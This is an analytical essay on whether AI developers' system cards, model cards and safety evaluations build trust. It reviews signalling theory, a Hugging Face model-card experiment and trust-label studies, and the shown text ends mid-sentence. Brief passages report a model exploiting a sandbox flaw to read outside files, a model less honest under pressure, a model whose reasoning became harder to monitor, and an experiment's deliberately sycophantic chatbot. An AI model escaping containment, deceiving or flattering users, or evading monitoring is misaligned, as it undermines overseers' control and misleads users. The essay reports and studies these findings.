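# Do Published Safety Evaluations and System Cards Build Trust in AI Developers?

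## What AI developers publish about safety and who is meant to trust it

AI safety disclosure is the practice by AI developers of publishing what they tested a model for, what they found, and what they did about it. The big developers now publish a document like this with most major releases. It covers questions such as whether the model could help someone make a weapon, how often it makes things up, and how easily a user can get it to break its safety rules. A few laws now require such documents, but developers were writing them before any law did. The usual argument for them is that openness earns trust.

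That argument might be right, but it is hard to check because a company that publishes a long safety report usually releases a better model on the same day, sometimes at a new price, under a well-known name.

### The documents

The oldest of these documents is the model card. Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed it in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2018), which appeared at a conference in January 2019. They wanted anyone releasing a trained model to attach a short document with its intended uses, its test results, and how those results differ across groups such as age, sex and skin type. According to *Aspirations and Practice of Model Documentation* (2022), the original template also had sections for the factors that affect performance, the metrics and the test data. Mitchell and colleagues gave two worked examples, a smile detector and a model that detects toxic comments. *A framework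 for fostering transparency in shared artificial intelligence models* (2021) reports that a card was meant to be a page or two long, and gives an early reason for having one, which is that people could compare several models and choose the one that suited the job.

The template works well for a smile detector but much less well for a chatbot that can write code and answer questions about viruses. It predates such models and, as *EvalCards* (2025) points out, has no dedicated place for safety evaluations or risk assessments.

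A system card covers the whole product, including the filters, usage rules and monitoring around the model. This is roughly the definition in *AI System Disclosures* (2024), a chapter of a report by the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration. *System Cards and the Public Form of AI Accountability* (Samadi, 2026) traces the name to a prototype that Meta published in 2022 to explain how Instagram ranks its feed. OpenAI then used the name for its GPT-4 document, which described the model's dangers and the work of more than fifty experts who had tried to make it misbehave. Since then, "system card" has mostly meant a long report, published around a release, on what a model can do, what risks the developer tested for and why the developer thinks it can release the model. The label still isn't standard, and Google DeepMind often calls similar material a model card.

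Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 is typical of the format. Fable and Mythos are the same model, but Fable is the public version and has extra blocks on biology and hacking. Anthropic published the card on September 1, 2026, and has since moved on to version 5.2. The card runs to more than 200 pages and reports tests in seven areas: catastrophic risks, hacking, responses to harmful requests, safety when the model acts through tools, alignment (whether the model does what people intend), the model's own welfare, and capabilities. The capabilities chapter takes about 40 pages, nearly all of it benchmark scores and similar results, so part of the safety disclosure also serves as marketing.

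The card also includes unfavorable findings. Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low", up from "very low", and found the model less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models. An outside tester saw the model exploit a flaw in its sandbox, the sealed environment meant to contain it, and read files outside. Anthropic rated the incident as low severity and said it was reporting it "for transparency". Anthropic also states that it ran most of the tests itself.

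Developers write far more about risk than they did in 2019, but some of them seem to write less about training data. NTIA found that Meta's card for its first LLaMA model broke the training data down by source, while the card for Llama 2 mentioned only a new mix of publicly available data. Anthropic's 2026 card likewise describes a "proprietary mix". Developers also edit their cards after publication. Within three weeks of publishing its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) on September 3, OpenAI corrected scores on a health benchmark, removed a confusing chart and expanded its account of what the alignment tests could not establish. A dated change log lists these changes.

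Developers also publish safety frameworks, which they write before any particular model exists. A framework defines which capabilities would be dangerous and what protections the developer will need once a model has them. Anthropic's is the Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's is the Preparedness Framework. The system card then applies the framework to a model. For instance, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.1 met one threshold for biological and chemical weapons, because it could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known weapon, but not the next, because it could not replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra "Critical" for hacking, its first model to reach that level, and its framework required safeguards even for use inside the company. Anthropic also periodically publishes a document, such as its *Risk Report* (2026) for August,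 that sets out claim by claim why it thinks the risk across several models is low. The public version is redacted.

The last kind of publication is the third-party evaluation report, in which an organization outside the developer describes its own tests. *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) is a recent example from SecureBio, which tests whether AI models could help people misuse biology. SecureBio got access to OpenAI's model on October 26 and sent preliminary findings four days later. In one of the tests, an early version with the outer filters switched off rarely refused the requests, though versions with all the production filters on refused every time. OpenAI then supplied an updated version that refused all the requests, and released the model on November 17. SecureBio took suggestions from OpenAI on how to get the best performance from the model but kept control of its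 methods. It posted its public summary on December 2, so customers who signed up on launch day could not have read it beforehand.

None of these documents is a certification. *Model Cards, System Cards, and Evaluation Reports* calls a model card "a structured disclosure, not a certification", and a system card is mostly a longer disclosure by the same developer.

### Trust, and whose

Trust here means willingness to rely on a developer or its product without being able to check it fully. Trustworthiness is how far the developer or product deserves that reliance. People often confuse the two, and the difference matters for safety reports because a polished report can raise trust in a company that hasn't earned it. A report can also work by lowering trust, as it should when it honestly describes a dangerous model.

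The goal should be calibrated trust, meaning trust that rises and falls with trustworthiness. Samadi worries that safety language can instead become "too fluent" and let public confidence drift away from the evidence. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a long commentary on the card for Anthropic's next release, shows calibration in practice. Zvi Mowshowitz agreed that the model had not crossed the higher biology threshold, and tentatively agreed that misalignment risk was still low. But he rejected Anthropic's decision that the model had not crossed a threshold on automating AI research, citing an estimate by METR, an independent evaluator, that AI was already speeding up research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9. Mowshowitz is a blogger who reads these documents more closely than almost anyone, so his response is weak evidence of how customers behave.

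Customers, investors and regulators all have some reason to read what developers publish about safety. Customers have to decide whether to use a model on their own data, and investors care about anything that could bring lawsuits, bans or lost sales. The day after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, Patience (2026) told business readers in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra*, a note from the advisory firm Futurum, that the model topped most of OpenAI's benchmark comparisons and that the system card documented a real decline in how easily people could monitor its reasoning. EconoTimes reported the risk ratings in the next card to readers of financial news in *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026). For regulators, Anthropic sets out how it meets California's and the European Union's rules in a separate Frontier Compliance Framework, which its system card draws on.

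It is hard for one document to serve all its intended readers. In comments to NTIA, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, focused on a model's prospective users. Mozilla thought cards could give regulators a starting point for investigations, and the US Chamber of Commerce wanted something the "average person" could understand. To address this, OpenAI has published a short version, *Safety overview* (2026), alongside the long card.

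### Three predictions

The optimistic prediction is that publishing increases trust in a developer. PwC, the accounting firm, told NTIA that standardized reporting "would help engender public trust", though PwC sells audits and so has an interest in promoting this view. In July 2023 seven developers, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, made voluntary commitments to the White House. These included public reporting of capabilities and limitations, under a heading about earning the public's trust.

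Developers tend to be more guarded in their own documents, where they talk about transparency without saying that it should lead to trust. Shortly before releasing Astra, OpenAI said it wanted to "be transparent about what risks remain". It had earlier told NTIA that outsiders could reasonably expect information on a system's effects and safeguards and should "have the opportunity to understand our approach". Anthropic comes closer to linking the two, since it keeps its compliance framework on a part of its website named "trust". Tom's Guide's *OpenAI just published a new safety report on AI development* presented OpenAI's Safety Evaluations Hub, a page of running test results, as a response to claims that the company wasn't taking safety seriously. If that reading is right, OpenAI expected publication to help its reputation.

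Others expect publication to change very little. Researchers at Berkeley told NTIA that releasing long model cards and system cards was "incredibly important" but that current practice was "not serving the needs of users or affected people and communities". The legal scholar Evelyn Douek has used the phrase "transparency theater" about social media platforms' reports on content moderation. Even Mowshowitz (2026), a diligent reader, admits in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that he skips parts of the card, because many things have to be there "in case something goes wrong" but look exactly the way one would expect. If he skips those parts, somebody choosing a chatbot on a phone is unlikely to read them.

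The pessimistic prediction is that disclosure lowers trust by advertising risk. Few people argue this as a theory, but it's easy to see in the coverage. When Astra came out, eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra* mentioned the gains in intelligence but said that "the more consequential details are in the company's safety disclosures", above all that the model had become harder to monitor. In June, Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* had similarly called a passage in Anthropic's system card, about safeguards on the use of the model for AI development, the "damaging part of the safety story". Two days after publication, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 carried a change log noting that the earlier text had described the initial version of those safeguards.

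Neither article measured what its readers came to believe, so the bad headlines don't show that trust was lost. A reader of the Astra card could conclude both that the model is riskier than the last one and that OpenAI is willing to admit it. Such a reader would trust the product less and the developer more, and a study that asks about only one kind of trust could miss this.

### Signals and silence

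Signaling theory, from economics, supports the optimistic prediction. A signal is an observable act from which outsiders can infer a hidden quality, and it is credible only if low-quality actors find it hard to copy. Michael Spence's classic example, from 1973, was the university degree. Employers can't see ability, but if able people find a degree easier to get, employers can learn something about ability from it even if the courses taught nothing useful. Any AI developer can write that it takes safety seriously, so outsiders learn nothing from the claim. Giving a body like SecureBio early access and letting it choose the methods is harder to copy, because a developer with poor safeguards would expect the tester to find out.

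A related but stronger argument is that disclosure by good developers will end up forcing nearly everyone else to disclose. Economists call this unraveling, and Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a version of it in 1981. Suppose three products are worth $90, $60 and $30 to a buyer. The buyer can't tell them apart and so offers the average, $60, for any of them. The maker of the best product loses $30 this way, so it discloses its quality and gets $90. The buyer now knows that the other two products are worth $60 and $30, and so offers their average, $45, for either one. That is less than the $60 product is worth, so its maker discloses too. The buyer can then work out that the last product is the $30 one and offers $30 for it.

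If the argument holds for AI, competition will lead developers to publish safety reports without a law requiring them, and a missing system card is close to the worst news a buyer can get. But the argument depends on many assumptions, and changing the numbers shows how much they matter.

The unraveling runs its full course only if disclosure is cheap. If it costs $20, the best seller still gains by disclosing, since $90 minus $20 is more than the $60 from staying quiet. The middle seller would end up with $40 and does better by staying quiet at $45, so the unraveling stops after one step and buyers can no longer assume that a silent seller is the worst. If disclosure costs more than $30, nobody discloses. For an AI developer, the drawbacks of disclosure include months of testing, hints to competitors, and headlines like the ones about Astra.

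Buyers also have to be able to check what is disclosed. If the maker of the $30 product can print "$90" on the box, the buyer learns nothing from the label and goes back to offering $60 for everything. The discussion of outside evaluators returns to the question of how far outsiders can check a system card when the developer ran most of the tests.

The buyer also has to notice and understand the disclosure. NTIA compared one-off technical documents to dense privacy policies, which put a heavy burden on the people they are supposed to inform, and found that differences between developers' documents made their models harder to compare. A buyer who can't tell from 200 pages that a product is worth about $90 will keep offering $60.

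The buyer also has to be suspicious of sellers who disclose nothing. Suppose a buyer pays $90 for a product whose seller discloses that it is worth $90, but infers nothing from other sellers' silence and keeps offering them $60. The middle seller then has no reason to disclose, and the worst seller collects $30 more than its product is worth. Experimenters have tested whether real buyers are this trusting.

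Unlike the dollar values in the three-product story, safety can't be measured on a single scale. OpenAI reported that Astra was better aligned than its predecessor but also harder to monitor, so it isn't obvious which of the two models is the "$90" one. Every developer can also appear to disclose by publishing a card, even if the card leaves out a test or says little about the training data. These omissions are harder to notice than a missing card, and NTIA noted that readers struggle to tell whether a developer is concealing something or simply doesn't know it.

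### What counts as good evidence

Theory can't settle which prediction is right, and the available evidence varies widely in quality. Opinion surveys are the weakest kind because they record what people say they would choose (stated preferences), which can differ considerably from what they choose when the choice is real (revealed preferences). People can tell a pollster that safety reports matter without giving anything up.

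Before-and-after comparisons use real behaviour. Researchers look at what customers or share prices did after a developer published something or failed to. These comparisons are hard to interpret because so much else happens at the same time. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), for example, includes a safety section but also announces a lower price, outputs up to 30% faster and a list of scientific feats. If sales rose that week, researchers could not tell how much of the rise was due to the system card.

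Experiments on invented products use random assignment to isolate the effect of a safety label. Some participants see a product with the label and others see the same product without it. Since price, capability and brand are identical, any difference in responses comes from the label. These experiments are less realistic, though, because participants often have nothing at stake. One could argue for ranking them below the before-and-after comparisons, especially those around an event that happened on a day with little other news. Relevance also matters, since a well-controlled experiment on a one-line label may be less informative about frontier system cards than a less controlled comparison that involves one. There is little direct evidence on those cards.

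Field experiments give the best evidence because they combine random assignment with real choices by people who don't know they are being studied, but they are rare. The main example for AI documentation is *What's documented in AI?* (2024), in which Weixin Liang and colleagues added model cards to models on Hugging Face and tracked their downloads.

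## Adding model cards to 42 models on Hugging Face

*What's documented in AI?* added cards to 42 models that people were already downloading. Nothing else about the models changed, including their price (free), abilities and makers.

The study dates from November 2022. Its cards were web pages of about 600 words for people choosing a model to build something with, so they were very different from a 200-page system card.

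### The experiment

The researchers started with the 5,000 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face and kept those that dated from 2021 or 2022 and had either no card or one of at most 100 words. They picked 42 of these, and a co-author who worked at Hugging Face wrote a detailed card for each, spending about 40 minutes per card. They uploaded 26 cards in the week of November 7 and the other 16 a week later. They also picked 92 other models that met the same conditions and left them unchanged. For both groups, they compared average weekly downloads in the three weeks before the upload with the three weeks after.

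In their preprint, Liang and colleagues report choosing the 92 comparison models at random, but they don't explain how they chose the 42. If they preferred models that were already becoming popular, the two groups would have differed from the start. So this may not have been a fully randomized experiment, and they call for larger randomized studies.

The researchers used difference-in-differences to separate the effect of the cards from other influences on downloads. They estimated this effect by taking the change in downloads among the models with new cards and subtracting the change among the comparison models over the same weeks. The method assumes that both groups would have changed by the same amount if nobody had written any cards, which is plausible for similar models but impossible to check directly.

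Some models get far more downloads than others, so the researchers first divided each model's weekly downloads by its own average before the upload. A value of 1.10 means 10% more downloads than before. They then fitted this equation:

Y = β₀ + β₁ × Treated + β₂ × After + β₃ × (Treated × After)

Y is the adjusted number of downloads. "Treated" is 1 for models that got a card and 0 for the others, and "After" is 1 for the weeks after the upload and 0 for the weeks before. β₀ is the comparison group's starting level and β₁ is the gap between the groups at the start. β₂ is the change in the comparison group. β₃, the extra change among models that got a card, measures the effect.

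For example, in the batch of 26 models, the adjustment makes both groups start at 1, so β₀ is 1 and β₁ is 0.

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models with new cards | 1.000 | 1.022 | +2.2% |
| Comparison models | 1.000 | 1.024 | +2.4% |

β₂ is therefore 0.024 and β₃ is 0.022 minus 0.024, or −0.002. A model with 1,000 downloads a week would have gone to 1,022 with a new card and 1,024 without one. In this batch, the cards did nothing that anyone could detect.

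### The other 16 models

In the batch of 16, by contrast, downloads of the models with new cards rose 29.0%, with a 95% interval from 10.6% to 47.5%. The difference from the comparison group was statistically significant (p = 0.01).

But the 29% is the total rise in downloads among the models that got cards (β₂ + β₃), so isolating the cards' effect requires subtracting the comparison group's change. The preprint doesn't give the size of that change, only that it wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.30). The cards added 29 percentage points if comparison downloads were flat, or 24 if they rose 5%.

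Weighting the two batches by size gives an average rise of about 12%, but it describes neither batch well. The interval for the 26 models runs from −1.5% to 5.9% and doesn't overlap with the other batch's interval.

Liang and colleagues suggest that Thanksgiving hid the effect in the larger batch, because people download fewer models on holiday however good the cards are. This explanation is not very convincing, because the comparison models were available over the same holiday, so subtracting their change in downloads should remove any general slump. There is also little sign of a slump, since comparison downloads rose by 2.4%. And Thanksgiving fell on November 24, within three weeks of both uploads, so the holiday overlapped with the period after the 16 models' upload too.

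A holiday could hide a real effect in a way that subtraction can't fix, but it should then have hidden the effect among the 16 models as well. The effect could be hidden if most downloads came from automated programs and only a few from people browsing. The programs would keep running over the holiday, so the total would barely change, but hardly anyone would be around to read the new cards.

The small sample seems like a better explanation. In a group of 16, a single model whose downloads quadrupled would raise the average by almost 19 points, and downloads can jump for many reasons, such as a popular tutorial. The journal version, *Systematic analysis of 32,111 AI model cards characterizes documentation practice in AI* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024), mentions a robust form of regression, which may have limited the influence of such outliers. The preprint reported the result in its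 abstract, but the journal version leaves it out of the abstract and presents the data in a supplementary figure. The caption still calls the effect "moderate", which is generous given that downloads rose sharply in one small batch and did not rise in the larger one.

### Why a card might raise downloads

Suppose the 29% is real. It still might have little to do with trust.

Download counts are a fairly loose measure of how many people decide to use a model. According to Hugging Face's *Models Download Stats*, the site currently counts every request for certain files, such as a model's configuration file, and doesn't remove repeat downloads by the same user. One company that loads a model onto fifty servers can therefore add fifty downloads.

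Cards also help people find models. Hugging Face's *Model Cards* explains that the file containing a card can begin with labels, such as language, license and training data, and that users can filter their searches by these labels. If the 42 new cards came with new labels, some of the models may have started appearing in more searches. This would raise downloads even if nobody read the cards' text.

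Model cards also affect usability, because someone who finds a model without documentation may not know what to feed into it or what the output means. A card that explains this makes the model more useful, even if the reader forms no view about whether the developer is responsible.

The cards developers were writing at the time fit this reading. Liang and colleagues also analyzed all 32,111 cards on Hugging Face as of October 2022, using keywords to detect what each one covered. About 74.3% had a section on training, but only 17.4% had one on limitations and 15.4% had one on evaluation. Among cards for the 100 most-downloaded models, 39% had a limitations section and 47% had an evaluation section. The share of cards with a limitations section was falling over time.

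These percentages describe the cards that developers wrote themselves. The 42 new cards were about three times as long as the average card and may well have covered limitations more often. But each model got all the sections of its card at once, so we can't tell from the experiment whether readers saw the developer as honest about bias or learned which code to use.

### What practitioners do with cards

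Research on how people use model cards mostly points to the line of code as the explanation. Hugging Face's *User Studies* describes a survey that asked eight people with varied jobs what they needed to know about a model. Three mentioned its task, two its training data and two how to run it. Bias and limitations also came up. The section on bias, risks and limitations ranked second among those that respondents would read first, but this may not reflect their priorities, because they mostly ranked the sections in roughly the order the survey listed them.

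Tang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating Uncertainties*, interviewed 17 developers who document generative models on open platforms. One complained of having to read "a very long page". Another said users of his model often skip the documentation and ask on Discord, a chat service, what the model does. A third had written at length about ethical issues but never got feedback on the section about bias and limitations. A fourth said of a similar section that people "will say that it is good, but they don't find it necessary".

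These are developers' impressions of their users, and many people read things without sending feedback. The impressions still matter because they affect what developers write next. Several interviewees concluded that the effort had limited value, and one asked why anyone would want to share their weaknesses.

Crisan, Drouhard and colleagues (2022) studied a different audience in *Interactive Model Cards*. They interviewed ten experts, four of whom weren't familiar with model cards, and then 20 analysts who use models at work without formal training in machine learning. Participants tried ordinary cards alongside versions that let them test a model on their own examples. *Interactive Model Cards* argues that documentation should encourage "productive skepticism", so that people don't rely on a model more than they should. This is close to calibrated trust, and it creates a problem for any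 study that counts downloads, because a good limitations section should persuade some readers that a model is wrong for them, and each would appear in the data as a lost download.

### Larger studies, weaker evidence

The same preprint also reports a download gap that looks much more impressive than the experiment's result. Models with cards made up 44.2% of the models on Hugging Face but drew 90.5% of the downloads. (The preprint's counts, 32,111 out of 74,970, give 42.8%.) These figures don't by themselves show that cards attract users.

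But causation could easily run the other way, since people who have built a popular model have more reason to document it. Well-known organizations tend to write fuller cards, and their models would get attention anyway. Downloads are also extremely concentrated. Kadasi, Kondam and colleagues (2025), in *Model Hubs and Beyond*, examined 1,207 sentiment-classification models and found that the top 100 had over 99.99% of the downloads. If the makers of the most popular models write cards, models with cards will get nearly all the downloads, even if no user reads the cards.

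Nobody has published a replication of the 2022 experiment. The larger studies from 2025 and 2026 are all observational, so they have the same problem.

The biggest study, *Learning From the Best* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026), analyzed 66,909 Hugging Face models. The median card had 451 words among the top tenth of models by downloads and 234 words among the bottom 80%. Card length was also the most useful of the 26 features in the study's best prediction model for popularity. But a randomly chosen popular model has a longer card than a randomly chosen unpopular one only about 65% of the time. Wu and colleagues say they haven't shown cause and effect. They checked whether cards discussed limitations only in a hand review of 18 popular ones. Of these, 17 had a code example and 12 had something on intended use, limitations, risks or misuse.

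Kadasi and colleagues come closer to the question of trust because they also tested whether the well-documented models were any good. Four annotators checked the cards of the 500 most-downloaded sentiment models against a 39-item template. The share of items with full information had a correlation of 0.619 with a model's download ranking, where 1 would be a perfect match, but never more than 0.231 with its accuracy. A thorough card is therefore a pretty weak sign of a good model, at least for sentiment models. It isn't a sign of safety either, since 96% of the cards had nothing on bias, risks and limitations.

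Model cards have become much more common since 2022. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) found them on 67% of all Hugging Face models, with a median length of about 238 words. In a review of 100 cards, *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) found that over 90% included evaluation metrics, but large gaps remained in the categories most relevant to safety.

This growth makes the original experiment hard to repeat. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) found some form of card on 498 of the 500 most-downloaded models in January 2026, so researchers would struggle to find 42 popular models without one. They could vary the cards' content instead. For example, they could add a code example to one randomly chosen group of cards and a limitations section to another, then compare how many downloads each group gained.

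## Experiments with trust labels on AI products

Experiments with labels are simpler than the Hugging Face study, where each card changed several things at once. People read about an AI product, some also see a small mark of approval, and all rate how much they would trust the product. A label contains no code and doesn't make a product easier to find, so higher ratings from those who saw the label probably reflect trust rather than convenience.

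Most of the products in these experiments are invented, and none of the labels resembles a system card. The experiments test how a short verdict affects people who have little other information.

### Certified and uncertified systems

Scharowski, Benk and colleagues (2023), in *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI*, surveyed 302 people in Switzerland, matched to the population by age and gender. Each participant picked one low-stakes use of AI (music recommendations, route planning or price comparison) and one high-stakes use (medical diagnosis, loan approval or hiring). They rated how much they would trust each system and how willing they would be to use it, on a scale from 0 to 100. They then learned about the Digital Trust Label, a real Swiss label with 35 criteria on security, data protection, reliability and fair treatment of users, and rated the same two systems again, assuming both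 had earned it.

| | Without label | With label | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust, high stakes | 49.4 | 58.5 | +9.1 |
| Willingness to use, high stakes | 52.9 | 61.3 | +8.4 |
| Trust, low stakes | 66.7 | 73.3 | +6.6 |
| Willingness to use, low stakes | 71.5 | 76.2 | +4.6 |

All four increases are statistically significant. They are easier to compare with other experiments when expressed in standard deviations, a measure of how much people's answers vary. Scharowski and colleagues report effects of 0.27 to 0.51, which they call small to medium. They appear to have divided the average change by the spread of the changes. Dividing by the spread of the original ratings, which is closer to what most label experiments report, gives about 0.2 to 0.3.

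The main weakness is that the same people answered the same questions twice, with an explanation of the label in between. Many could have guessed what the researchers hoped to see. No second group rated the systems twice without a label, so we can't tell how much of the rise came from guessing. The foundation that owns the label also paid 2,500 Swiss francs towards the sample, although the researchers say they designed and analyzed the study independently.

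Random assignment solves the first problem, and *Beyond Black Boxes* (de Almeida, Glaum and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments that used it. Participants imagined applying for a job through MyJob, an invented AI system that would decide whether they got an interview. Some saw a label for "trustworthy AI" and others didn't. All participants then rated, from 1 to 7, how competent MyJob was ("cognitive trust"), how caring and principled it was ("affective trust"), and whether they would use systems like it.

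The second experiment added a more detailed label, which listed seven requirements for trustworthy AI from an expert group set up by the European Commission. The third used a sample that roughly matched the British population, and half of its participants rated a music recommender instead of MyJob. The table gives the gap between people who saw a label and people who didn't, in points on the seven-point scale.

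| Experiment | Participants | Label | Cognitive trust | Affective trust | Intention to use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 128 | Simple | +0.95 | +0.84 | +1.10 |
| 2 | 232 | Simple | +2.06 | +1.53 | +2.21 |
| 2 | 232 | Detailed | +2.63 | +1.97 | +2.46 |
| 3 | 846 | Detailed | +0.79 | +0.94 | +0.64 |

All the effects are positive, but their sizes are inconsistent. The simple label had twice the effect on intention in the second experiment as in the first, even though the researchers used the same invented system and recruited both samples through social media or private messages. The 95% intervals for the two estimates don't overlap. The detailed label had about a quarter of its earlier effect when the researchers tested it on a broader sample. The third experiment is the most believable because it is the largest and its participants are the most like the general public. Its effects are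 about 0.4 standard deviations for intention and 0.7 to 0.8 for trust.

Even these effects are less impressive than they look. In the third experiment, the experimenters explained beside the label that a specialist foundation had awarded it after a panel of experts verified the system against the Commission group's criteria. They had more or less told participants that experts found MyJob trustworthy before asking whether it was, so a change in the ratings was to be expected.

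De Almeida and colleagues also argue that labels increase adoption through trust. Once they control for both kinds of trust, the label has no clear effect of its own on participants' intention to use MyJob. But participants answered all the questions in one sitting, so someone who had already decided to use MyJob might have rated it as competent for that reason.

Scharowski and colleagues found that labels raised ratings more for high-stakes uses than for low-stakes ones, while de Almeida and colleagues found no difference. Scharowski's Swiss participants already trusted the low-stakes systems fairly well, so their ratings of those systems had less room to rise.

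### A null result

*In seal we trust?* (Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues, 2024) reports that seals generally made no difference to how much participants trusted an AI system, but that trust rose among those who trusted the institution that issued the seal.

One explanation is that a seal only helps a system of middling reputation, because people who already trust a system don't need the seal and people who strongly distrust it won't be persuaded by one. In *Bridging the Communication Gap*, Fischer, van der Staay and colleagues (2025) attribute this "tipping point" explanation to the team that reported the null result. Wischnewski belongs to both teams. The Swiss data fit the explanation only partly. The low-stakes systems, which started with high ratings, did gain less. But willingness to use the hiring system rose from 36 to 64, compared with a rise from 75 to 80 for price comparison.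 A rating of 36 isn't extremely low, and only 66 people chose the hiring scenario, but the explanation gives little reason to expect the largest gains there.

The issuer seems like a better explanation. Scharowski and colleagues describe a certifier as a "trust surrogate" because people who can't judge an AI system rely on a body that can, which only works if they trust that body. The studies that found effects described impressive certifiers, with expert panels and criteria from academics or a European Commission group. If participants in the null study were split between people who trusted the issuer and people who didn't, averaging the two groups could have hidden a real effect in the first.

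This isn't conclusive, because people who trust institutions may be more trusting in general, including of AI, and might have given higher ratings anyway. To settle the question, researchers would need to keep the seal the same and randomly vary its issuer.

Whether people understand a seal may matter too. Wischnewski and colleagues found that participants most wanted seals to verify the AI system, but understood verification seals the least. People who don't understand what a seal certifies can judge it only by the name on it.

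### Trusting the product and trusting the brand

Some trust labels have several levels, whereas a certification label is either present or absent. In *The Impact of AI Trustworthiness Labels on the Perception of AI Products*, Pfeuffer (2026) tested a traffic-light label on 100 German speakers. Green, yellow and red stood for high, intermediate and low trustworthiness. The products were fictional smart fridges and voice assistants, each with its own picture and the logo of a made-up brand. Every participant rated 16 products, some with a traffic light and some without, and half of the products also had an advertising slogan.

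Trust, acceptance and intention to use all rose from red to yellow to green. Pfeuffer reports the results as Bayes factors, which measure how much more likely the data are if an effect exists than if it doesn't. The factor for trust has 232 digits, which leaves no real doubt that the colours affected trust but doesn't show how large the effect was. Participants also said they would pay more for a product with a better light, though they weren't actually buying anything. The slogans made no difference.

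A green light made people trust the fridge more, but it didn't improve their opinion of the company that made it. At the end, participants saw the brand logos again and rated each brand from 1 to 9. These ratings were about 25 times more likely if the labels had no effect than if they had one.

If the same is true of AI developers, a good safety report might help sell a model but do nothing for the developer's reputation. It is too early to conclude this, because participants had seen each brand only once, under a nonsense name, among 15 others, and many probably couldn't remember which logo went with which colour. Pfeuffer suspects that one exposure was too few and proposes showing each pairing several times. People who have used ChatGPT for years would easily remember whose product it is.

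Participants who said they knew more about AI trusted green products more and red products less than other participants did. Pfeuffer assigned the colours at random, so trust in a particular fridge could not be right or wrong, but calibrated trust would look like this if the lights were accurate. The pattern may also have been distorted because low ratings had little room to fall further.

### Products without a label

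The unraveling argument depends on buyers treating silence as bad news, which Pfeuffer's participants didn't do. They rated unlabelled products about the same as products with a yellow light, halfway between red and green. Average trust in unlabelled products was only about 2.5 out of 5.

*Instilling (Dis-)Trust in AI Products* (Pfeuffer, 2025) reports an earlier experiment with 102 people that gave the same result. Its labels covered only data security and privacy, and participants rated the unlabelled products before seeing any labels. They may have chosen middling answers because they had no information. The 2026 experiment mixed labelled and unlabelled products, and people still treated the unlabelled ones like those with a yellow light.

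If real buyers do the same, the maker of a red product gains by leaving the label off, and the maker of a yellow one has no reason to show it. Only green products would then carry labels, and the unraveling would go no further.

In De Almeida and colleagues' third experiment, seeing a certification label on one system seemed to lower people's cognitive trust in another system without a label. Each person rated two systems. One group saw a label on one of the two, and the other group saw no labels. The first group rated the uncertified system 3.92 out of 7 for cognitive trust, compared with 4.21 in the other group. Their intention to use it was also lower, at 3.03 compared with 3.32. There was no clear effect on affective trust.

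Part of the conflict comes from how the experiments presented systems without a label. Pfeuffer left the label off. De Almeida and colleagues told all participants that some AI systems had earned a certification label, and stated beside each unlabelled system that it "has not received a certification label". This is much closer to disclosing bad news than to saying nothing, and real products rarely carry such a notice.

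The meaning of a missing label also depends on the type of label. When a label can only mean a pass, a product without one may have failed. With a traffic light, a product that did badly should be showing red, so a missing label could reasonably mean that nobody has tested the product yet. Pfeuffer's participants learned what the three colours meant but apparently had no reason to think that the makers of unlabelled products were hiding a bad result, so it may have been quite sensible to treat those products as average.

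The conflict is also smaller than it appears. The penalty for lacking a label was about 0.3 points, and 3.92 is close to the middle of a seven-point scale. People in the group that saw no labels gave around 4.2 to systems they had been told were uncertified. So participants in both studies were fairly generous to unlabelled products, and seeing a certified rival made them only slightly less generous.

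That penalty is also puzzling. De Almeida and colleagues say they randomized the order of the two systems. If the label always stayed with the same system, as their description suggests, half of the "exposed" group rated the uncertified system before seeing any label, so the penalty should have appeared only in the other half. Yet they found no significant effect of order. Perhaps the label moved with the order and their description is unclear. Otherwise, it's hard to see how a label could lower ratings that people had already given.

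*The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (Bhattacharya, 2024) also provides evidence on the effects of not disclosing an AI system's quality, based on people's performance rather than their ratings. In this laboratory experiment, participants tried to detect lies with advice from an AI system. When the system was poor and participants didn't know it, they did worse than they would have on their own. Once they learned how good the system was, their performance recovered. A good system helped them whether or not they knew its quality.

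This is stronger evidence than a rating because relying on the adviser had measurable consequences. Bhattacharya found that people contributed to the problem by expecting too much of an unknown AI system. Silence therefore protected the bad adviser, and it did the good adviser little harm because people benefited from the good one's advice anyway. If customers behave like this, the developer of a good model has less reason to publish its test results than the unraveling argument assumes.

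### Labels that report a fault

Developers also publish unfavorable findings about their own models, but most label experiments don't test how people respond to them. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, with 2,610 people and a chatbot that was actually sycophantic.

The fault was sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users and agree with them even when they are wrong. Participants described a real dispute from their own lives and discussed it with the chatbot over eight turns. The researchers had instructed the chatbot, a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o, to treat the user's actions as reasonable and morally acceptable. A banner stayed above the conversation throughout, and its wording depended on the group:

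- The first group saw no banner.
- The second read only that the chatbot was an AI and not a human.
- The third read that it was an AI and "may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong".
- The fourth read the same warning, plus a sentence about harm to people's relationships and well-being.

Telling people that the chatbot was an AI had no detectable effect. The two warnings about flattery lowered moral trust, meaning trust in the chatbot's ethics and sincerity, by 0.18 and 0.16 standard deviations. Each warning lowered trust in its performance by 0.11 standard deviations. These drops are small. A randomly chosen person who saw no banner would have more moral trust in the chatbot than one who saw the third group's warning about 55% of the time, compared with 50% if the warning had no effect. People who saw a warning also found the chatbot a little less objective and were a little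 less likely to want to use it again.

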